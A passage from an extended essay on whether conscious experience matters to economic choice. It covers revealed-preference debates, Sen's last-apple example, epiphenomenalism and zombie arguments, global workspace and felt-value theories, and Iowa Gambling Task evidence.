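Most economists who use this method also consult other evidence. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that such evidence has no place in testing economic theories. Suppose someone proposes a new theory because of what people say or what a brain scan shows. Economists can test any new predictions it makes about choices by observing choices, and if it makes none, the change is vacuous. Either way, "the non-choice evidence that motivated a novel theory becomes irrelevant", in a passage quoted in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* (Schipper, 2009).

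An economist might interview patients awaiting back surgery and learn that they dread the wait. If dread affects their choices, some should be willing to pay for an earlier date, and a hospital could test this by offering one for a fee. If a theory that includes dread predicts the same choices as one that doesn't, Gul and Pesendorfer would say that dread adds nothing to economics, though they need not deny that patients feel it.

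In *The case for mindful economics*, the economist Colin Camerer replies that evidence other than choices can be useful before the relevant choices exist. He points out that past choices are a poor guide to demand for a product unlike anything on sale. He also describes an experiment on ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. He and his colleagues estimated each participant's aversion from choices about money and found that it varied with activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Extending this relationship to people with no activity there gave a predicted value of 0.85 for patients with damage to that region, and the patients' own choices later gave 0.82.

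The match is impressive, but agreement between two numbers is a weak test. Gul and Pesendorfer can also say that the result fits the first half of their dilemma, since the patients' choices tested the prediction. But Camerer's team had learned something from the scans about choices that nobody had yet observed. Such evidence is relevant even if choices can later confirm it, just as a weather forecast is relevant even though people can later see the weather for themselves. The prediction was based on brain activity and required no assumption about what the patients felt.

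### The last apple

Amartya Sen's objection goes to the notion of consistency itself. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. His best-known example is a dinner guest who declines the only apple left in a basket. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. If x is taking nothing and y and z are apples, her choices are:

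from {x, y} she chooses x

from {x, y, z} she chooses y

Suppose someone likes apples but is too polite to take the last one. She takes apple x when there is another apple in the bowl, but takes nothing (y) when x is the only one left. She has chosen x when y was available and y when x was available, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) shows how to repair the theory by listing the options that a norm forbids in each situation and comparing the guest's choice only with the options that remain. With one apple in the basket, the norm forbids taking it (y), so taking nothing (x) no longer reveals that she prefers nothing to an apple. With two apples, the norm allows every option, so choosing y reveals that she prefers an apple to nothing, and this no longer contradicts her first choice.

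The repair works, but it supports Sen's point, because the economist still has to find out what the norm is. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on what a norm may forbid, so an economist who was free to invent norms could rationalise any choices by supposing that a norm forbade everything the person did not choose. The economist could instead treat "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options, but this raises the same problem, since enough redescription makes any behaviour consistent. Asking the guest about the norm would help, and so would watching her eat alone.

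Sen's argument depends on the guest having a reason that her choices alone do not reveal, but not on her feeling anything. She might follow the norm out of habit, without feeling embarrassed, and her choices would look just as inconsistent to anyone who didn't know about the norm.

### What a theory is about

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, separate two claims that are easy to confuse under the name of revealed preference: that choices are the only evidence economists may use, and that economic theories are about nothing but choices. The first does not imply the second. They compare economics to archaeology, where researchers dig up pots but their theories are about the people who used them. Similarly, an economist could rely only on evidence from choices and still conclude that people have preferences that cause their choices.

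Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that if economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real. Physicists believe in the particles that their best theories require, unless they have some reason to doubt the theories. The best theories of economic choice similarly require something that works as a preference and something that works as a belief.

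Dietrich and List also use a version of Sen's example to show why this matters in practice. A guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, and when the large one is missing she takes the small one. She may be following a rule of politeness, or she may want the other guests to think well of her. Both explanations fit what she did, but they could have different implications for how she would report her reasons and what she would do elsewhere, for instance if nobody could see her. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept the difference in what she would do as a prediction about choices. They would have to deny any difference between explanations that predict the same choices everywhere, and Dietrich and List see no reason to accept that denial.

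On their account, a state is a preference at least partly because of what it does, such as moving a person to act. Christopher Clarke thinks this creates a dilemma. If any feature of Eve's brain may count as her preference, however contrived, then the claim that she prefers Aerosmith means little more than that she would choose Aerosmith, which Gul and Pesendorfer could accept. If only certain features count, the claim means more, but economists who make it must also make risky assumptions about her brain and about how easily her choices could change.

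The risk seems worth taking for what an economist would gain. In Clarke's own example, the state that makes Eve choose Aerosmith might also make her smile when she hears the band, and might grow stronger after she spends time with other fans. An explanation should supply claims like these, about what would change if the state changed. If they were false, the economist would learn that Eve's "utility" was only a summary of her choices.

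None of this requires Eve to enjoy the music. Dietrich and List explicitly set aside what it feels like to have a preference and consider only the role preferences play. They mention that rival explanations may involve different experiences, which would lead people to give different reports. But there they treat experience as possible evidence about why someone chose, which is separate from whether the feeling itself moved Eve to choose.

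### A machine that makes the same choices

Burkhard Schipper's reply comes closest to depending on conscious experience. He imagines a black box that selects x when it could have had y. Gul and Pesendorfer define welfare by choice, so an economist who follows them must conclude that whatever is in the box is better off with x. The economist then learns that the box contains a machine. Schipper expects most economists to feel tricked and withdraw the claim about welfare. The choices are the same, so the economists must be responding to another kind of evidence.

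He supports this with a simple proof. For any person and any finite list of options, the person's choices from every possible set of those options fit in a finite table, and one can build a machine that looks up each set and returns the recorded choice. Nobody could tell the machine and the person apart by offering them those options. A large model trained on human choices would be a similar but less exact substitute.

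Schipper also proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible machine, whether its choices satisfy a given list of axioms. He takes an arbitrary program and builds a machine that first runs it and starts choosing from a consistent table only if the program stops. Deciding whether the machine's choices satisfy the axioms would then mean deciding whether the program ever stops, and Turing proved that no general method can do that. Because such a procedure would start from a full description of the machine, the theorem limits what anyone could work out from knowing its insides as well as from watching it choose, and so gives no special reason to look inside.

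The lookup table is the stronger argument. Gul and Pesendorfer can answer that they use "welfare" as a technical term and never claimed to measure how well anyone's life is going. That answer is consistent, but it means their theory can't be used to judge whether surgery was good for the woman, which is one of the things people want to know about her choice. Schipper also points out that Gul and Pesendorfer's own work on temptation starts from a person who craves a hamburger at lunchtime. When he replaces the person with a machine, the story becomes absurd. They accept such stories as motivation for a theory, but not as part of its content.

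Schipper concludes that anyone who wants to say which machines have welfare must look at how they decide. This does not show that welfare requires experience, because a lookup table differs from the woman in how it works as well as, presumably, in feeling nothing. To isolate experience, we would have to compare her with something like the imaginary creature that reacts exactly as if in pain but feels nothing. Someone who thinks that welfare depends on how life feels would say that the operation could benefit the woman but not the creature. That difference is about what the choice was worth to her and does not explain why she made it.

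## The view that consciousness exists but does no work

Epiphenomenalists hold that experience is real but does not affect anyone's choices. On their view, the woman's brain causes her pain, but the pain plays no part in her ringing the hospital. An economist can leave experience out of a theory of choice without deciding whether epiphenomenalists are right.

In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), the biologist T. H. Huxley compared an animal's consciousness to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing its machinery. He thought the same was true of people, so that the feeling of willing an act is only a "symbol" of the brain state that causes the act.

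Part of his evidence was a French soldier with brain damage from the war of 1870, who sometimes fell into a trance in which pins and electric shocks produced no sign of pain. Once, while the soldier was writing a letter in this state, someone pulled away the sheet he was writing on. He carried on writing on the sheet below, and did the same each time another sheet was taken. After signing the last one, he looked back over the almost blank page and wrote corrections in the places where the words on the missing sheets had needed them.

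Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the soldier was unconscious in the trance. Even if he was, the case shows only that people can do a great deal without consciousness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, the soldier drank vinegar as readily as water. This suggests something he lacked in the trance normally affects what people choose, though he may have lacked much besides experience.

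### Nothing left for experience to cause

Present-day epiphenomenalists rely less on such cases than on an argument about causes. Its best-known form is the exclusion argument of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Applied to the woman's hand reaching for the phone, it runs:

- Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, so something in her brain and body was sufficient to move her hand.
- Her felt pain is not physical.
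- An event with one sufficient cause does not have a second, separate one, except in rare coincidences, such as two bullets reaching a victim's heart at once.
- So her felt pain did not move her hand.

The causal closure of the physical is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. People came to accept it because physiologists kept finding physical causes for what bodies do, and never found anything that only a mind could explain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes epiphenomenalism as a theory of last resort, for those who can give up neither closure nor the belief that experience is something more than physical. Helen Yetter-Chappell, one of the few philosophers who defend epiphenomenalism today, argues for it from these two claims.

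Physicalists give up the belief that experience is something more than the physical. Yetter-Chappell explains the disagreement with two examples. Water and H2O always occur together because they are the same thing, whereas flu and its symptoms occur together because the virus causes the symptoms. She thinks the brain causes pain the way the flu virus causes a fever. A physicalist can say that pain is a kind of brain activity, just as water is H2O, in which case pain has whatever effects that activity has.

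This reply has to identify mental properties, as well as mental events, with physical ones. Suppose a soprano sings the word "freedom" on a high C and a window shatters. Her singing broke the glass because of its pitch and loudness, and the meaning of the word made no difference. Similarly, the pain might be a brain event that moves the woman's hand only because of its electrical properties, while its painfulness makes no difference. To rule this out, the physicalist has to say that painfulness is itself one of the physical properties that make the hand move.

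List and Menzies would question the premise about second causes, because they think an intention can make the difference to an act even when the underlying neurons were sufficient for it. This doesn't show that a non-physical pain causes anything. If a locomotive's whistle had not sounded, perhaps the boiler would have been cold and the train would not have moved, but that doesn't make the whistle a cause. To test whether it is one, we would have to silence the whistle and leave the engine alone. Similarly, if closure is true, removing only the woman's feeling of pain while keeping her brain activity exactly as it was would not stop her ringing the hospital.

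The exclusion argument therefore shows that experience has no physical effects if it is non-physical and closure is true. A dualist (someone who thinks experience is non-physical) can still reject closure. Avshalom Elitzur, who calls himself a reluctant dualist, suggests that the hunger a fox feels and the fear a rabbit feels may make them run somewhat faster than physical causes alone would make them, but physiologists have found no such effect.

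### A duplicate that feels nothing

The best-known argument that experience is not physical uses the imaginary creature that reacts exactly as if in pain but feels nothing, which philosophers call a zombie. In David Chalmers's version from the 1990s, a zombie is physically identical to a person but has no experience at all. Chalmers finds no contradiction in this description and infers that zombies are logically possible, although he thinks the laws of nature probably rule them out. If they are logically possible, the physical facts do not guarantee experience, so experience must be something additional. The woman's zombie twin would also ring the hospital, so experience, if it is something additional, seems to make no difference to behaviour.

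Frank Jackson's story of Mary is another argument that experience is something extra. Mary has spent her life in a black and white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like, which suggests that there are facts beyond the physical ones.

The possibility of zombies does not by itself show that experience makes no difference. Suppose the woman's pain is non-physical and helps to move her hand. A duplicate without pain would then lack one of the causes of the phone call, and might not make it. We can be sure that the zombie would make the call only if we already accept the closure premise, that the physical causes are enough.

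Physicalists object to an earlier step in the argument. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine a glass of water that contains no hydrogen, but such a glass is impossible. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar suggests that we are equally ignorant about experience. If some undiscovered kind of physical fact explains experience, people who think they are imagining a complete physical duplicate of us are imagining one that matches us only in the respects they know about. Mathieson accepts this and concludes that researchers should not assume either that consciousness is physical or that it isn't.

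A defender of the zombie argument will answer that any new physical fact would only tell us more about how the brain is arranged and what it does, and that we could still imagine all of that without feeling. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows what the missing facts would be like. Fitch and colleagues compare the puzzle to the old belief that living things needed a vital spark, which biologists abandoned once they could explain what living things do. Their point about learning from pain also implies that a zombie could not behave exactly as we do if experience does anything that nothing else could do. They admit that this argument may assume what it is meant to prove. The zombie argument leaves a real puzzle about why brain activity feels like anything, but it gives no separate reason to think that the feeling has no effects.

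### Awareness as a report of finished work

The psychologists Halligan and Oakley (2021) argue in *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine* that unconscious brain systems do everything that people usually credit to consciousness. In their model, an unconscious "central executive structure" selects the most relevant products of perception, memory and planning, and assembles them into a running "personal narrative". Awareness passively accompanies this narrative. On this account, the brain systems that produce the feeling of pain are also sufficient to make a person cry and protect the injured part, so the feeling itself does not cause either response.

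Halligan and Oakley support this view with evidence that much happens outside awareness. A minute of speech can involve 10,000 to 15,000 events in the nerves and muscles, but the speaker is normally aware only of the words that come out. People with blindsight respond to things they say they cannot see, and in Benjamin Libet's experiments preparatory brain activity began before people reported intending to move. In an experiment by Robert Kunzendorf, people looked at a picture on one side of a fixed point while imagining the same picture on the other. The closer the imagined picture came to the real one in vividness, the better they were at telling which one they had imagined. They can't have been judging by how faint it looked, so Halligan and Oakley infer that the brain was unconsciously keeping track of each image's source.

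Mathieson (2024), in *Psychological Epiphenomenalism*, grants for the sake of argument that unconscious processes can perform every high-level function that conscious ones can, but it doesn't follow that they always do. A practised driver can change gear without thinking, but a learner may have to attend to every movement. There is also some evidence that conscious processes are better at following a cue to switch tasks, while unconscious ones can be better at learning complicated rules. Ran Hassin, the psychologist who proposed that unconscious processes can perform all the high-level functions, denies that his proposal makes consciousness idle. Brain activity that comes before awareness doesn't rule out a causal role for consciousness either, because something can have an earlier cause and still be a cause itself.

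Mathieson also notes that much of this evidence depends on what people say about their experience. Researchers know that a patient with blindsight lacks visual experience largely because the patient tells them so. If experience never affects speech, it is unclear why researchers should trust the report. Halligan and Oakley could answer that the same unconscious process produces both the experience and the report. Mathieson reasonably says they would need evidence for this, but nobody has shown that the experience itself produces the report either.

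In *Consciousness, Causation, and Confusion*, Mathieson makes the more serious criticism that such psychologists often start by assuming consciousness is non-physical and has no function, and then find that it does nothing. Halligan and Oakley describe their position as "epiphenomenal property dualism". They think there is only physical substance, but that it has mental properties as well as physical ones, and that the mental ones cause nothing. Anyone who accepts this position hardly needs experiments to show that consciousness does nothing. Someone who thinks awareness is itself a brain process can accept every experimental result and still want to know which brain processes cause what a person does when they are aware of something.

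In Halligan and Oakley's model, the personal narrative affects behaviour, and only the awareness that accompanies it has no effect, like Huxley's whistle. The executive draws on the narrative when it selects what to tell other people, and parts of the narrative go into memory. Halligan and Oakley think that sharing it gave our ancestors an evolutionary advantage. Information that a person can report and remember is close to what Block calls access-conscious, and here it affects what people say and what their listeners then do.

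Mathieson's own case that access consciousness affects behaviour is weaker than his criticism. *Psychological Epiphenomenalism* relies on the success of specific plans, so it is open to the objection he raised later that year against Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs, that such experiments do not test whether being conscious of the plan matters. He also defines an access-conscious state as one with an enhanced causal role, for instance one that is more likely to produce its effects. Access consciousness therefore has effects by definition, but this doesn't show whether feeling does. The psychological evidence supports the modest conclusion that awareness affects behaviour less than people suppose.

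### Neither working nor idle

Thomas Clark (2010), in *Respecting Privacy*, argues that experience isn't even epiphenomenal. He thinks a scientific explanation of behaviour may use only things that any suitably placed observer could check. A surgeon who could watch every nerve cell in the woman's body would see the conditions under which she hurts, but not the pain itself. Her pain therefore has no place in a scientific explanation of her phone call, even as a by-product with no effects, though it does belong in her own explanation, "I rang because it hurt". Clark holds that these two kinds of explanation never interact, and he calls experience "causally orthogonal" to the physical world. Unlike Huxley, he also doubts that the brain causes experience, because he would expect other people to be able to observe such an effect.

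Clark concedes that if pain were identical to some brain activity, it would have all the causal powers of that activity. He rejects the identity because other people can observe the activity but not the pain. But people can know about one thing in two ways. A woman with her eyes shut can feel where her hand is, while a nurse can see the same hand. Similarly, being in a brain state might be one way of knowing about it, and observing it another.

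Clark's rule about observation is also too strict, since physicists explain events by particles that nobody has seen. He could answer that instruments detect the effects of particles, whereas pain has no effects of its own, but whether pain has effects is the point in dispute. On what people choose, he agrees with Huxley that the brain and body "don't need consciousness to get the behavioral job done". He is right that feeling as if pain caused an action doesn't prove that it did.

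Illusionists accept that the woman's brain registers damage, treats it as urgent and leads her to say that it hurts, but they deny that her state also has a private, indescribable felt quality. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory suggests how people could come to believe in such a quality. He proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a model of the body, and that this model misrepresents attention as a non-physical inner experience. Halligan and Oakley borrow from this theory, but they note that Graziano thinks consciousness helps guide behaviour.

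One objection to illusionism is that an illusion of pain would itself hurt. Illusionists can reply that a misleading model would produce exactly this conviction. Nicholas Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, takes a position in between. He thinks sensations are ideas by which the brain represents what is happening to the body, just as the text of *Moby-Dick* represents a white whale without being white or whale-like. But he doesn't call sensation an illusion, because he denies that the person is misinformed.

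Illusionism avoids the exclusion argument because a brain's representation of pain is physical and can cause a hand to move. But illusionism also denies that pain has the felt quality it seems to have, and people who are more certain of that quality than of any theory of the brain will reject it.

### Whether evolution would have kept an idle trait

William James rejected epiphenomenalism in 1879. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), he said that the view gave experience no more power over the brain than a shadow has over a traveller's steps. He and many later critics appealed to evolution. Natural selection favours traits for their effects on survival and reproduction, so if experience evolved because it was useful, it must affect behaviour. Fitch and colleagues, introducing a 2025 Royal Society theme issue on consciousness, say that selection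 is "blind to any posited inert inner contents". In the same issue, Humphrey assumes that such a surprising faculty can hardly be a by-product.

Consciousness could be a by-product, though. Blood is red because of the chemistry that lets it carry oxygen, and Halligan and Oakley think awareness similarly comes with useful brain systems without being useful itself. Clark also says selection favoured the brain's control systems and not the experience that goes with them. According to Fitch and colleagues, Irina Mikhalevich warns in her theme issue article that deciding between adaptation and by-product is harder than it looks, and that the answer may differ between sensory experience and pleasant or unpleasant feeling. Fitch and colleagues also cite schizophrenia and dementia, in which disturbed consciousness goes with disturbed behaviour. This is weak evidence, since both conditions disturb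 the brain too.

James had a better argument, based on how well feelings suit their occasions. Burns hurt, and food is pleasant to someone who is hungry. If feelings affect behaviour, this is easy to explain, because animals that enjoyed being burned would have died young. If feelings do nothing, an animal that felt delight every time it pulled its paw out of a fire would have survived just as well. The comparison with the redness of blood doesn't answer this argument, because redness doesn't suit the job of carrying oxygen in the way that pain suits injury.

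The argument also assumes that pain by its nature tends to make a creature avoid things. Without this assumption, someone who believes that feelings have effects would still have to explain why pain causes avoidance and pleasure doesn't. The assumption is plausible, but an epiphenomenalist can reject it and treat the link between injury and pain as a basic law of nature. This leaves unexplained the striking fit between how bad injury feels and the harm it does.

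### How people could talk about an inert experience

Suppose the woman tells her surgeon that her back hurts. If epiphenomenalism is true, the pain did not cause her to say so. Her zombie twin would say the same words for the same physical reasons. Chalmers called the resulting problem the paradox of phenomenal judgement, which Yetter-Chappell sets out in steps. The twin has the same brain as the woman, so it seems to have the same beliefs, formed in the same way. But the twin has never felt pain, so it knows nothing about it. If nothing distinguishes the woman's belief from her twin's, she doesn't know about her pain either. Epiphenomenalists would then be unable to justify their starting claim that people have experiences.

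Yetter-Chappell answers that the twin doesn't share the woman's beliefs. Only someone who takes beliefs to be purely physical would think the twin does, and a dualist shouldn't take them that way. In her view, the woman is the conscious being that her brain produces, and her beliefs are conscious beliefs. The woman knows about her pain because it is part of her, so it doesn't have to act on her first.

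This may explain how the woman knows that she hurts, but it doesn't explain what she says, because her vocal cords are physical. William Robinson answers that an experience and the report of it have a common cause. Strøm-Hansen (2021) defends this answer in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*. Two newspapers may print the same agency story without either copying the other, and someone who reads one can learn what is in the other. A report of pain could likewise be a reliable sign of pain without being an effect of it.

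A reader who doubts that the newspapers match can buy both and compare them. Only the woman could compare her pain with her report, and if she said that they matched, her brain activity would have made her say so whether or not she felt anything. The epiphenomenalist can reply that a reliable law linking the brain to experience is enough, even if nobody can check it. This reply is consistent, but it implies that people whose brains worked the same way would have written every argument for epiphenomenalism in the same words even if nobody had ever felt anything. A physicalist who identifies pain with the brain activity that produces the report avoids this problem. An epiphenomenalist can treat the pain scores in the woman's file as evidence that she was in pain, but must deny that the pain caused her to give them.

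## The view that awareness and feeling guide choice

Most people would say the woman rang the hospital because her back hurt and she had thought about what to do. Scientists who agree have two theories of how consciousness could guide a choice, and someone could accept either one and reject the other. In global workspace theory, which is about access, conscious information guides choices because many systems in the brain can use it at once. The felt-value theory is about experience, with pleasant and unpleasant feelings serving as an animal's guide to what is good or bad for it.

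### Broadcasting information around the brain

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later worked out how neurons might implement it. The theory assumes that the brain contains many specialised systems that work unconsciously and in parallel. According to *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, these systems exchange information only along fixed or learned pathways. The brain can therefore handle a lot of input at once, but it has trouble with problems that need systems that don't normally communicate to work together.

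According to the theory, the workspace solves this problem. Information from the specialised systems competes to enter it, and most of it fails to get in and stays unconscious, as *Carving Nature at Its Joints* explains. The workspace has room for only a few items at a time, which it sends to the other systems, including those for memory, planning and speech. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* adds that this broadcast connects the receiving systems to each other.

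Suppose that pain wakes the woman at four in the morning. The fact that her back hurts wins the competition, and the workspace broadcasts it. Her memory then supplies the related fact that the pain also woke her on the two previous nights, and this enters the workspace too. So does her doctor's earlier remark that the wait for an operation is nine months. Her planning system can now combine these facts with her wish to pick up her grandson, who will be much heavier in nine months. She already had all of this information, but nothing had brought it together. She now concludes that she should ring the hospital this week.

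The broadcast also reaches the systems for speech, so she can tell her surgeon why she wants the operation. If the surgeon replies that she mustn't lift a child for months afterwards, that reply can enter the workspace too and change her plan.

The theory fits blindsight quite well. According to *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior*, a person has to see something consciously before responding to it in a flexible, non-routine way. On this account, the thirsty patient doesn't reach for the glass in the blind area because the visual information never gets to the systems that plan what to do about thirst.

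*Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* objects that a workspace which stores a little information for a few seconds is poorly suited to solving complex problems. But the woman doesn't need to hold her whole problem in mind at once. She can think about the risks on Monday, remember her conclusion, and compare it with the benefits on Thursday. A bigger problem is that Baars's version doesn't explain why one thought wins the competition over another. If the thought of her pain keeps winning over the thought of surgical complications, that explains much of her decision, but we would still want to know why it wins.

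### Thinking in order to talk

Even if conscious information is widely available, it may do little to control each action as it happens. Masicampo and Baumeister (2013), in *Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions*, argue that unconscious processes mostly control behaviour in the moment. By "conscious thought" they mean reflection and deliberation, not sensations. They think it influences behaviour indirectly, by letting people relive the past, imagine the future and work out what they could say to others. They add to William James's claim that thinking is for doing by suggesting that much conscious thinking is for talking.

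The woman doesn't consciously direct her fingers as she dials the hospital. But the night before, she may have imagined telling her daughter that she had turned the operation down, and found that she had no good reason to give. Masicampo and Baumeister argue that such a simulation brings out objections from different parts of the mind before she acts, and that it relies on rules she learned from other people, such as those of grammar and arithmetic. They claim that the unconscious mind can process only single words, and that combining words into a sentence takes conscious thought.

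Evidence for this view comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to think in a particular way. In almost every popular sport, mentally rehearsing a movement improves performance nearly as much as physically practising it. Negotiators do better when they consider the other side's point of view. When people have to think about and explain their actions, those they deal with become more cooperative and trusting.

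These results are good evidence that reflection changes what people do later. But most of them come from the 2011 review by Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs, so Mathieson's objection applies here too, because the experimenters did not compare conscious with unconscious rehearsal. Admittedly, it is hard to imagine anyone following an instruction to picture a tennis serve without being aware of picturing it.

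The evidence that unconscious processes control moment-to-moment behaviour has also weakened since 2013. Masicampo and Baumeister rely partly on experiments in which reading words about achievement made people try harder without knowing why. Other researchers have since failed to reproduce the results of many such experiments.

### A test against a rival theory

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually strict test of workspace theory against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself. Integrated information theorists expect to find this ability mainly at the back of the brain, whereas workspace theorists emphasise the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Supporters of both theories agreed in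 advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned some participants' brains, recorded magnetic fields from others', and used electrodes implanted in those of 34 patients with epilepsy.

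They first checked which areas contained information about what people were seeing. A computer could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using the electrodes at the back of the brain, and with about 70 per cent accuracy using the prefrontal electrodes. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The computer could also detect which way a face was turned, but only from the electrodes at the back. The magnetic recordings gave a faint prefrontal signal, which may have leaked from elsewhere.

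The theories also made different predictions about timing. Workspace theorists expected a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern, though a looser search found one that came close. Integrated information theorists expected activity at the back of the brain to last as long as the picture did, and 25 of the 657 electrodes there showed this pattern.

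Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, but the researchers did not find it. Workspace theory predicted brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects. The researchers did not find this with their planned measure either, but they did with another measure they tried afterwards.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to say which theory had won. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction held up fully, and workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

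These results tell us little about decisions. Participants saw every picture clearly and only had to spot occasional targets, so nobody compared choices made with and without awareness. The results count against specific claims about where and when the brain broadcasts information. Workspace theorists could revise those claims and still hold that broadcast information guides choice.

The lack of information in the prefrontal cortex about which way a face was turned is a bigger problem for workspace theorists, because people plainly saw the direction. Either the workspace extends well beyond the prefrontal cortex, or people experience some things that the brain hasn't broadcast, as Block thinks happens with the pneumatic drill.

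### Feeling as a stand-in for fitness

In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) think that experience evolved to give animals rough signals of what affects their reproductive fitness. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but no animal can observe its own fitness, which depends on things like the gene pool of the next generation. An animal can, however, feel hungry. Hunger usually goes with a need for food, so animals that found it unpleasant and acted on it were more likely to survive. The valence of hunger, its unpleasantness, both signals that something is wrong and pushes the animal to eat.

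Supporters of this view distinguish feelings from reflexes. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away before it hurts, so the pain cannot have caused that movement. The pain affects what she does afterwards by making her care about the burn and learn to avoid the stove.

Ukachoke (2026) makes nearly the same distinction in *The causal efficacy of consciousness*. On his account, reflexes that come before the pain are not caused by it, but nobody could remember or report what a pain was like unless the pain itself had supplied the brain with that information. Epiphenomenalists would reply, as they usually do, that something in the brain causes both the pain and the report.

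Feelings also let an animal compare things that have little else in common. Moncoucy and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats put up with cold to get tastier food. Suppose the cold counts as −3 for a rat and the tasty food as +5. The trip is then worth +2, so the rat goes. If the food were ordinary and worth only +2, the trip would be worth −1 and the rat would stay in the warm. The experiment is good evidence that rats weigh cold against food. It is much weaker evidence that they do this by feeling, because any system that converts both into a single quantity, such as an economist's utility function, can make the same trade without feeling anything.

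In the last part of the theory, feelings become aims in themselves. Sweetness once led our ancestors to scarce sources of energy, but people now eat sugar for the taste even when it harms them. Some people parachute off cliffs for the thrill. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law in economics, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They argue that nobody can fully explain such behaviour without mentioning the experience people seek. People who seek pleasure are trying to recreate a feeling, and few think about the opioid receptors involved.

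Chronic pain may be a good example. Suppose the woman's scan shows that her back is in no danger. Her pain is no longer a useful warning, but she still wants it to stop, and she might accept the risks of surgery for that reason alone. An account that mentioned only her survival would leave out why she rang the hospital.

This is Moncoucy and colleagues' main answer to the charge that experience is a by-product, but it is incomplete. The relief the woman hopes for is in the future, so it can't cause her phone call. Her expectation of relief can cause the call, but an epiphenomenalist will say that brain activity produced that expectation and that her past feelings played no part. The remark about opioid receptors doesn't settle the matter either, since someone can want water without knowing that it is H2O.

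### Pain that people don't mind

People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia can feel an injury but don't care about it. According to Moncoucy and colleagues, they show no distress, don't ask for the painful stimulus to stop, and don't protect themselves even when it could do lasting damage. After an anterior cingulotomy, a brain operation for chronic pain, some patients also say they feel pain but don't care about it.

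Asymbolia is a problem for the view that access alone guides choice. People with asymbolia can say where they are hurt, so the information has reached the systems for speech, but it doesn't move them to do anything about the injury. If the woman had asymbolia, she could tell her doctor that her back hurt and still see no reason to have an operation.

Moncoucy and colleagues conclude that pain is normally useful because it is unpleasant. But asymbolia typically comes from damage near the insular and cingulate cortex, or from drugs that act on the brain's opioid system. Either cause changes the brain's processing as well as the feeling, so, as with the anaesthetised foot, the cases can't show which change matters. A physicalist who thinks that unpleasantness is a kind of brain processing can still accept the conclusion. For everyone else, the cases show that detecting an injury is not enough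 to make someone avoid it, but leave open whether whatever else is needed has to be felt.

### The Iowa gambling task

Far more research has gone into whether emotion helps people choose when they can't work out the odds. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were weak and they made poor decisions. His somatic marker hypothesis is that people learn to associate bodily reactions with the likely outcomes of their options. If an option has gone badly before, considering it again triggers a reaction that acts as an alarm.

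Damasio's group tested this with a card game, which Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) describe in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. A player receives $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, choosing each time from one of four decks. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, and every card in C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. The net result for every ten cards is:

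decks A and B: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250

decks C and D: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

In 1997 the group reported that healthy players began to prefer the good decks, and to sweat slightly when about to choose from a bad one, before they could say which decks were good. Patients with ventromedial damage did not sweat in advance and played badly. Several of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

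Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected the healthy players had known more than they said. The original experimenters had asked only broad questions, such as how players felt about the game. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and after every ten cards from then on, asking them to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses.

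Each time they were asked, most players could name one of the two decks that had done best for them so far. They reported this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it. Nearly all the players who chose well could give figures that justified their choice. In a later reply, Maia and McClelland (2005) added that at least 80 per cent of players knew by the 50th card that the $50 decks were the good ones.

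Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both sweating and knowledge in 32 people playing the Iowa Gambling Task. After about 40 cards, most knew enough to guide their choices. Until then, they sweated no more in anticipation of the bad decks than of the good ones. So the bodily warning does not seem to come before the knowledge, at least in this game.

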